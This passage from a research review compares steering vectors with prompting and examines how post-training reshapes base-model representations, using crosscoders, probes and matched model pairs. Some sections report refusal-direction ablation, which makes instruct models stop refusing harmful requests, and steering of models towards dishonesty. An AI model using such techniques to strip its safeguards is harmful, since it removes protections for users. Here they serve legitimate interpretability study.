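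To separate the two components, they used tasks where the behaviour doesn't continue. A model asked for the antonym of "big" is done once it writes "small". Across 16 tasks of this kind, vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. In another test, they took the vector averaged over prompt and answer and removed its component along a direction from pre-answer states. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. So a good part of what made the averaged vectors work was already present before the answer.

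States at the end of the prompt also contain irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the state that the same final question and opening words produce without the preceding instruction and examples. In Gemma, this raised the success of averaged vectors to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast with negative examples and 0.288 without subtraction. Stolfo and colleagues' matched pairs serve the same purpose. None of Ye and colleagues' tasks was a format constraint, so these numbers may not hold for instructions to write in lowercase or JSON.

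### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on a larger scale. The benchmark tests whether a method can work each of 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated requests. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A separate test measures how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

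| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly outperformed the steering methods, and its lead was much larger in the 9B model than in the 2B model. The table also shows that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it steers, since the probe's direction detected concepts almost as well as any other but was nearly useless for steering.

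Later work has narrowed the gap with prompting, mostly by training the vectors to produce the desired output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained interventions both to promote and to suppress a concept, and came substantially closer to the performance of prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute part of the poor performance of sparse autoencoders to bad labels. They matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The relabelled features performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. They also point out that the comparison favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

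*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports a steering method that compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting still beats the simple steering methods, but no longer all of them. AxBench tests whether a method can make a model express a concept, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a different task from making it write exactly six bullet points.

### Sufficient, but in use?

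If adding a vector makes a model write in lowercase, this shows that the vector's direction can cause lowercase text at that layer and strength. A written request for lowercase might still work through other directions, or through the same direction at only a few tokens.

Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write a reply under an instruction, then used teacher forcing to run the same reply after the prompt without the instruction. The prompt offset is the difference between the two sets of hidden states. When a prompt made Llama-3.2-3B's replies sycophantic, the offset was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Other models and attributes behaved similarly. A constant vector can't reproduce this variation, and neither can a formula like Stolfo and colleagues', which brings every token to the same projection.

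Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

h' = h + a · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the steering direction, a sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned. The intervention is zero at tokens where w·h + b is negative. They trained such modules in two ways, either to match the activations of the prompted model or simply to make the prompted reply more probable. For attributes that don't fit a single direction well, the second objective could steer better, even though nothing in it keeps the activations close to those under prompting. Success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an intervention copies the model's own mechanism. The same caution applies to the trained vectors that have caught up with prompting.

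To test whether a model uses the direction when it follows a written instruction, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether only compliance drops. Stolfo and colleagues added their format vectors, with or without the written constraint, but didn't remove them. Ye and colleagues did remove a direction, but from a steering vector rather than from the activations of a model following an instruction.

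When researchers add a vector at every token, they also can't tell whether the model would maintain the signal by itself. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector and added it at only a few prompt tokens. On AxBench, this worked better than traditional vectors applied to the whole sequence. A brief intervention can therefore affect a whole reply, though the text the model has already written may carry part of the effect.

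Finally, a vector that produces an effect with one set of weights may not produce it with another. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the hidden states during fine-tuning. Their vectors point from the model's own answers towards reference answers, so they don't represent instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 64% of school mathematics problems after this training, compared with 59% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the vector again when the trained model answered questions removed the gain. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors were less sensitive to a change of weights. Vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models also steered the corresponding base models, and in the 2B base model they worked better than its own vectors. The base model can evidently respond to such directions before any post-training.

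## What the base model already represents and what post-training changes

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the mechanisms for following instructions exists before post-training since 2023, when Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 examples. They explained this result with the superficial alignment hypothesis. As originally stated, and quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), it holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.

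The hypothesis is about abilities, but it also suggests that a post-trained model mostly uses its base model's representations, and that training mainly changes how they affect the output. The opposing view is that post-training builds representations the base model lacks. Researchers test these views on matched pairs, each consisting of a base model and the post-trained model made from it.

### Attention and layers

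*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. It used gradients to estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced the response, and looked for patterns in the attention heads and feed-forward layers. After tuning, the models recognised the instruction part of a prompt better, and their responses depended on it more consistently. The attention heads captured more word relationships involving instruction verbs, and the feed-forward layers had "rotated" their existing knowledge towards the tasks users ask for. *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with copies trained on one task each. The base model already resembled these copies on tasks such as sentiment analysis but not on translation, and instruction tuning on more than 60 tasks closed most of this gap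 from layer 10 of 32 onwards.

### Moving directions from one model to the other

Similar representations may still play different roles in two models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by extracting a direction from one model and applying it in the other. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, mostly in three versions: base, supervised fine-tuned (SFT), and final instruct.

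For truthfulness, they computed a difference-in-means direction between true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones. They used it as a probe and added or subtracted it to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They tested each direction on statements about a subject that hadn't been used to compute it. On cities, the base model's direction classified 95.9% of the Llama instruct model's activations correctly, and the instruct model's own direction classified 94.7%. Over six sets of statements, the two accuracies never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points. The two directions also steered the instruct model about equally well. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip of the answer, the base direction scored 0.90 on cities and the instruct direction 0.88.

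For refusal, Du and colleagues contrasted 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones. They then removed the direction while the model processed harmful requests, which should stop it refusing, and added it on harmless requests, which should make it refuse. For these tests they also used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The table gives the share of replies that began with a refusal:

| Post-trained model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
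|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | remove, harmful | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama SFT | add, harmless | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama instruct | remove, harmful | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama instruct | add, harmless | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma instruct | remove, harmful | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma instruct | add, harmless | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen instruct | remove, harmful | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen instruct | add, harmless | 3% | 68% | 27% |

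Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited use in post-trained models. Their results for the Llama and Gemma instruct models clearly support this. But in Qwen, removing the base direction worked nearly as well as removing the model's own refusal direction. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model also produced more refusals than adding it to the base model (85% against 59%).

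The most likely reason for the contrast with truthfulness is that a model can learn to tell true statements from false ones by predicting text, but learns to refuse largely through post-training. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal" direction may mostly reflect that the topic is harmful. The base and instruct directions also come from different token positions, because Du and colleagues chose the most effective token separately for each model. In Llama, this was the fourth-to-last token of a plain prompt for the base model and the last token of the chat template for the instruct model. Directions from such different positions could differ even if training had changed little.

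Refusal directions transfer better from the instruct model to the base model than the other way around. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kissane and colleagues in which an instruct model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Evidently, the base model's later layers can already turn such a signal into a refusal. The base model may lack only a reliable link from a harmful request to the signal.

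To study stored facts, Du and colleagues also patched activations from a true statement into a false one about a different city, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The maps of the base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Before computing the correlation, they set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so it mainly shows that the same few places stand out in both models. When they patched between models, activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. The failures could also mean that the facts are the same and only their format has changed.

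Post-trained models also differ from base models in how confident their predictions are. One possible cause is entropy neurons in the last layer, which sharpen or flatten the output probabilities without changing the order of the tokens. Du and colleagues used the weights to identify ten such neurons in each model, and eight to ten of them were the same before and after post-training. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But an unchanged neuron can still receive different input, and comparing weights wouldn't show this. Du and colleagues left instruction following to future work because they found it hard to define and to verify in a base model.

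### Crosscoders and false discoveries

Du and colleagues had to decide beforehand which properties to compare. A crosscoder can find differences without such a list. It is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on the activations of two models at once, so that both share one dictionary of features. When the models process the same token, each feature j has a single strength fⱼ but a separate direction for each model. Leaving out constant terms:

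h(base) ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

h(chat) ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

The directions are called decoder vectors, and their lengths (norms) indicate how much each model uses a feature. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compared the norms with

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖))

Δ is 0.5 when both norms are 1, and the feature counts as shared. Δ rises to 0.975 when the chat norm is 1 and the base norm is 0.05. Features with Δ above 0.9 count as "chat-only", but post-training did not necessarily create the concepts they represent.

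Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are products of the training objective. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original objective punishes poor reconstruction and adds a penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

penalty = λ · Σⱼ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

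This penalty can erase a feature from the base model's side of the dictionary, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and a model's activation contains an amount b of the concept. The crosscoder then chooses the norm x that minimises (b − x)² + λx, which is

x = max(0, b − λ/2)

With λ = 0.5, a feature present in an amount of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets norms of 0.75 and 0, respectively. The feature therefore looks chat-only, even though the base model weakly represents the concept.

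The other artefact, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. One shared feature adds f · (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) to the training loss. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together add f · ‖d(chat)‖ + f · ‖d(base)‖, which is the same amount, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which one feature was labelled chat-only, the other was labelled base-only, and both pointed in exactly the same direction.

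To detect these errors, they took each chat-only feature and computed how well it explains the base model's activations. They looked for the factor β that minimises

Σ ‖β · fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) − h(base)‖²

over many tokens, and divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models contain it equally. They call this Latent Scaling. Applied to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, it detects Complete Shrinkage. Applied to the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct, it detects Latent Decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the original crosscoder failed at least one of the two checks.

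A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch and does not penalize the norms. Two features for one concept now take up two of those places, so training favors a single shared feature. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed both checks. Some respond to harmful requests, stereotypes, questions about the model's own feelings, or false claims by the user. Others respond to something closer to instructions, such as requests for a summary or a rewrite, or the length of reply that the user wants.

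To test whether these features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with those of the intact chat model. At the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap to the intact model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. The dictionary works better for the start of a reply than for what follows. All its features together closed 78% of the gap at the start but 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that no feature captures, closed slightly more of the gap than the features did.

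About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to chat-template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they closed about as much of the gap between the two models as when they added the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what post-training changes therefore seems to occur at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Some of this is expected, since base models have no chat format and little reason to represent its markers usefully.

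Later crosscoders, such as those in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), also use BatchTopK. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still calls the comparison of norms noisy, and adds that even when crosscoders reserve features for each model, many of those features represent shared concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that now responds to different text, so a feature that passes every check could be either.

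### Does post-training make processing "controlled"?

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) make a stronger claim. They argue that post-training changes how models process repeated words, from automatic processing in base models to controlled processing in instruct models. They borrow this distinction from psychology, where automatic processing is fast and driven by the stimulus, while controlled processing is slower and depends on context.

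They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a model classified nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, while the earlier trials stayed in the context. The measure was

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and priming was the change in this margin since the first appearance. By the fourth, the margin had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven base models, no matter how many words came in between. In the eight instruct models the change ranged from +3.8 to −4.1, and in five of them priming clearly weakened as the distance grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, priming in the instruct models fell steadily with size, from +3.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to −4.1 at 14 billion. A second experiment, in which the models completed sentences, also found weaker priming that faded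 with distance in the instruct models, but no reversal.

The difference between base and instruct models is large and fairly consistent, but the measurements don't establish that it is a difference between automatic and controlled processing. When "tiger" comes up again, the context already contains "tiger" followed by its earlier answer, so a base model can do well by copying that answer. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, about 85% of the base models' priming disappeared, so most of it depended on the answers rather than the repeated word. In the instruct models, the same change mostly turned priming negative. This could be a sign of careful re-evaluation, but it could also be a reaction to the dots, which are unusual input for a chat model.

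They also disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted priming. In the Llama 3 base model, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. This is good causal evidence that priming in base models depends on attention to the earlier occurrence. In the instruct model, priming barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. But attention and priming were almost unrelated in the instruct models, so ranking heads by that relation was unlikely to identify the ones that matter there.

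The comparison is also confounded because only the instruct models received a chat template. Ren and Wang got the same result when they varied the wording of the task, but every version kept this difference. They concede that the instruct models might simply have learned to avoid repetition. In psychology, control also means that a person can adjust processing to a goal. Researchers could test for this by telling a model either to reuse its earlier answers or to ignore them, and checking whether priming changes accordingly. The results so far show that repetition has a weaker and more context-dependent effect in instruct models.

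### Exposing or building

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the superficial alignment hypothesis measurable. They ask how many bits long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights. A short program means that the model already contains most of what the task needs.

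On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints, the best programs found reached 26.6% with a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B and 68.5% with the pre-trained model. Reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits, or three megabytes. With the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any higher. Pre-training thus makes good performance possible, and post-training greatly reduces the program length needed to achieve it. The post-training data included training examples for this benchmark, which may explain part of the reduction. The measure also doesn't show whether the three megabytes connect existing representations to the output or build new ones.

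Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside six matched pairs of 4 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He compared the models' answers with those of linear probes, using a score called d′ that is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to rate false statements as truer than true ones. The highest possible score was 4.54, and the probes reached it in every base model. The answers often didn't:

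| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In Apertus and OLMo 2, the base models already represented the information, and post-training made the answers reflect it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes again distinguished the two well in all models, but d′ for the answers fell by 0.34 on average after post-training. He used the same plain prompt for the base and post-trained versions of each model, so a chat template can't explain the drop.

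To locate the changes, Laubrock copied activations between the base and SFT checkpoints. Copying the SFT model's layer 16 activations (of 32 layers) into the base model at just the few tokens after a negated statement completely corrected the base model's answers. This agrees with the crosscoder results on template tokens, although Laubrock's prompts contained no template. The tokens after the request seem to matter because the model prepares its answer there.

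The two models differed in earlier layers. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations transferred 82% of the repair, and still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how this model represents a negated statement, even before the question appears. In Apertus, the same intervention never transferred more than 23%.

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI-written. On other newspaper texts, d′ rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On students' chat messages it fell to −0.58, because the signs of AI authorship in news are misleading there. A probe trained on news in the base model before fine-tuning predicted how the fine-tuned model would rate each chat message, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared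 with 0.04 for the model trained with random labels. Fine-tuning had connected the answer to a representation the base model already had, and the model used it even where it gave the wrong result.

The evidence that post-training exposes existing representations is therefore strongest for facts, truth and authorship, where directions, activations or probes from the base model remain useful after post-training. The best evidence that it also changes representations comes from refusal in the larger instruct models and negation in OLMo 2. Even in these cases, post-training may not be building new representations, since the base model can act on an instruct model's refusal direction and the upper layers of the OLMo 2 base model could use the altered statements. None of these experiments compared matched base and post-trained models on an instruction such as "answer in Spanish", so it is still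 an inference that the pattern extends to instruction following.

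## When a direction begins to drive the output

Researchers can compute a difference-in-means direction from any two sets of prompts, but adding it to the activations may not change the output. For example, refusal directions from the Llama and Gemma base models have little effect on their instruct versions, although truthfulness directions from a base model also steer the instruct model. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that make a model perform a task even when the model's output map can't decode the task from the residual stream.

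If post-training connects existing directions to the output, a direction should have little effect on the output in a base model and much more in its post-trained version. This is hard to test because a base model can fail for unrelated reasons, and pretraining itself changes how much a direction can affect the output.

### Readable early, usable late

Pythia is a family of base models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers. After 1,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps, the probes already separated the classes almost perfectly in every model.

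Xun then added the probe's direction to the residual stream and measured how far the correct answer's logit moved relative to its strongest competitor. In 43 of the 48 model-checkpoint combinations, the effect was no different from that of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative, all of them early in training. About two of 48 such comparisons would cross the threshold by chance, so these exceptions may not mean much. No effect exceeded 0.016 logits.

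The models did come to use the information. The score for how well the 12B model's own answers separated the classes rose from 0.524, near chance, to 0.909 by the end of pretraining. Some pathway must carry the information to the output, but adding the probe's direction evidently doesn't activate that pathway. This fits the AxBench results, in which probes detected concepts very well but were the worst at steering.

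She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found a later change. They lightly fine-tuned checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model of about 7 billion parameters, on dialogue, using the same procedure for each. Then they added vectors for six emotions and had ChatGPT rate the replies. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply. Prompts could make the model express anger earlier. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust began working later and remained weaker.

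The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint because the raw ones rarely produced usable replies. One, for example, answered an insult by announcing a new music album. Since the fine-tuning was the same for every checkpoint, the change in steerability must come from pretraining. Two base models can therefore differ in steerability just because their pretraining differed, which complicates comparisons across model families.

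### An analogy vector in seven pairs of models

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, made such a comparison between seven base models and their instruct versions, using explanation by analogy as the behaviour. Xu took 1,000 concepts from ELI5, a collection of questions from internet forums, and put each into prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically" and "Explain [concept] using an analogy". The analogy vector is the difference-in-means direction between the two kinds of prompt at their last token. Xu used 600 of the concepts to extract the vector, 100 to choose the layer and 300 for testing.

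To steer, Xu gave the model the technical prompt and added α times the vector at one layer, at every token position. At α = 2, the original vector made Gemma repeat "imagine" up to 40 times. Xu therefore removed the components that directly promote this word and similar ones. For an output direction d, this means

v′ = v − (v·d / ‖d‖²) · d

The vector lost only 1–5% of its length, and the repetition mostly stopped.

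A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for analogy quality (A), fluency (F) and instruction following (I). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/A + 1/F + 1/I)

In the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, steering with the analogy vector raised the analogy quality score from 3.22 to 3.94, while asking for an analogy in the prompt gave 4.54. Random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22, and subtracting the analogy vector lowered it to 2.41. The main text says the subtraction test used prompts that invite analogies, but the appendix describes technical prompts, so it is unclear what the vector suppressed. Still, the controls are good evidence that this direction affects analogies in this model. Xu didn't run them on any other model, including the base models, which are central to the main claim.

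The table gives the best steered scores for each pair. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the instruct model's next-token probabilities. The last two columns compare the analogy vectors of the base and instruct models, first at the best-matching pair of layers and then at the layers Xu selected for steering.

| Pair | Base score | Instruct score | KL, instruct | Cosine, best match | Cosine, steering layers |
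|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.100 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.094 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.086 | 0.66 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.059 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.033 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.069 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in every base model, and that its effect on the output grows with "instruction exposure", the total amount of instruction data in a model's training. On this account, Gemma's base models don't respond to the vector because their training included no instruction data. Qwen's base models respond almost as well as the instruct models because their pretraining included a lot of it.

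### How much of the gap comes from the score

The Gemma base models scored about 1.2 for instruction following in every condition, because they continue the text instead of answering. Suppose that steering nevertheless made one of them write perfect analogies in perfect prose. Its score would be

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) = 2.43

The 9B instruct model scored 3.90 and the steered base model scored 1.36, a gap of 2.54 points. Even if the vector worked perfectly, the base model could score at most 2.43, so at least 1.47 points of the gap would remain. The steered base model scored well below 2.43, so it didn't write fluent analogies either, but much of the gap exists only because a base model isn't trained to act as an assistant.

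Xu also doesn't report how the base models score without steering, which makes the high Qwen scores hard to interpret. The steered Qwen-2.5-14B base model reached 3.05, but its instruct version scored 2.98 without steering. A model can evidently score about 3 by giving a coherent technical answer.

This is partly because the judge's scores were too high for answers without analogies. It gave the instruct models' unsteered answers between 2.6 and 2.9 for analogy quality, although 1 is supposed to mean "no analogy". Fifteen human raters, who scored replies from three of the models, gave the unsteered answers 1.32 on average, the steered ones 3.16 and the prompted ones 3.80. The judge mostly ranked replies as the raters did, but understated the difference between replies with and without an analogy. The base model's score of 3.05 could therefore mean that the vector works, or only that this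 base model can answer questions.

The gap of 0.09 for Qwen-2.5-14B is also unreliable because it comes from the 100 prompts that Xu used to choose the layers. On the test prompts, with α = 2, the same instruct model reached 3.78. If the base model stayed at 3.05, the gap would be 0.73, close to Llama's 0.77, though a stronger push might also have raised the base model's score.

### Does instruction exposure explain the differences?

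Xu proposes KL divergence as a measure that doesn't depend on a base model's ability to answer. It is defined as

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p and q are the next-token probabilities in the two runs, with and without steering. A value of 0 means that steering changed nothing. In the Gemma-2-9B base model it never rose above 0.018 at any layer, and Xu infers that the direction isn't connected to the output. In the Qwen-2.5-32B instruct model it was only 0.004, and here Xu infers that the direction is already connected, so that steering merely reinforces an existing pathway. If a low value can mean either, KL divergence can't tell the two apart. Xu's discussion section even describes the Gemma base models' KL divergence as high.

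The length of the added vector may also affect the result. Xu adds each model's own vector without first scaling the vectors to a common length. A short vector moves the probabilities less than a long one, even if the later layers are equally sensitive to both.

The cosine similarities don't form a gradient either, because Llama has the lowest best match, although Xu places it between Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's similarities are near 1 only when Xu searches all pairs of layers. At the layers selected for steering, they fall to between 0.15 and 0.46, so even in Qwen, the vectors that steer the base and instruct models point in rather different directions.

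The larger problem is that nobody measured instruction exposure. Xu's table lists both Llama-3.1 and Gemma as trained only on next-token prediction, with no instruction data. Yet Xu places Llama midway on the gradient, apparently because its results fall there. Gemma's label also needs qualifying, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the Gemma 2 recipe used knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's predictions. Qwen's exposure is the best documented, since the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding instruction data to the pretraining of Qwen2 and earlier models.

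That leaves three families, which also differ in architecture, data and tokenizer. The three Qwen base models are all in the high-exposure group, but their scores range from 2.57 to 3.05. That spread is wider than the 0.22-point gap between Llama and the lowest-scoring Qwen model. Because Xu tested only one style of explanation, it is also unclear whether a vector for formality or caution would rank the families in the same order. The results fit an effect of instruction data, but they fit equally well with the simpler possibility that some base models are better at answering questions.

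### Putting the same vector into both models

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by using the same vector in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. They studied backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

Researchers ran the same reasoning texts through a base model and a reasoning model, and recorded activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. Subtracting the average activation over the texts gave a vector for each model, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model's vector didn't directly promote words like "wait", so its effect must depend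 on how later layers process it.

This is better evidence than Xu's that post-training can make an existing direction drive the output, because the difference can't come from extracting a worse vector from the base model. But it comes from only one pair of models. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding random noise to the activations also raised that share, though far less than the vector did. The direction was present in many contexts without backtracking, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

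Base models do respond to some steering vectors. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports this effect with vectors for different kinds of reasoning, and argues that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

### Steerability by training stage

Comparing a base model with a finished instruct model doesn't show which stage of post-training caused a given change. The developers of OLMo-3 published checkpoints after each stage, and Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, tested seven of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. AntiPaSTO trains a small modification of the model's weights instead of adding a vector, and a coefficient turns that modification towards honesty (+1) or dishonesty (−1). The training data were 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model honest or dishonest. The test set was 1,360 moral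 dilemmas with yes-or-no answers.

The score, Steering F1, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction:

net = max(0, correct flips − wrong flips)

precision = net / (net + flips on unrelated questions)

recall = net / number of honesty questions

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose steering flips ten of 100 answers to honesty questions the right way and two the wrong way. It also flips eight answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour. The net improvement is 8 answers, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.08, which gives an F1 of 0.138, or 13.8 on Clark's scale of 0 to 100. Clark also weights flips by the model's initial confidence and penalises weak shifts in probability.

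The OLMo-3 base model scored 0.0. The other checkpoints belong to two branches, one for ordinary chat (Instruct) and one for reasoning (Think):

| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The scores are too small to support Clark's suggestion that safety training installs filters that block the steering, while reasoning training keeps the model's internal structure flexible. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B. Even in the final Think model, only 14.5% of answers to honesty questions changed sign. Clark reports a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 points between training runs, about as large as the difference between the best and worst checkpoints. The base model's score of zero is also ambiguous, because the formula gives zero both when nothing flips and when wrong flips equal or outnumber correct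 ones.

The two branches may not be separate either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which reuses part of the OLMo-3 recipe, describes that recipe as supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, followed by instruction tuning and then DPO. If the Instruct checkpoints were made this way, they have had reasoning training too. The score would then rise from 0.0 to 4.2 with the first stage of post-training and fall with each later stage leading to the Instruct model. This would fit the idea that some post-training helps and more of it can hurt, but drawing that conclusion would first require a replication with several training runs per checkpoint.

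### Building the connection during pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, nothing rewards a model for responding to a direction that researchers will extract later. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, changed this by giving the model a separate control channel from the start. They describe the problem with a simple identity, where f is a property of the upcoming text:

p(next token | text) = Σ over f of p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

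Suppose f is whether the text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can change its inference. Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle, receives f separately from the text. They divided the training documents into segments, used a sparse autoencoder to label each segment with features of its content, and grouped these features into 844 units. An encoder receives a signal specifying which units are active or inactive, and the part of the model that generates text attends to the encoder's output. Information can't flow from that part back to the encoder, so the text never changes how the encoder represents a given signal.

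The channel describes text that the model hasn't seen yet, so using it lowers the training loss. If Y is the next segment, C the preceding text and F the signal, the largest possible saving is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

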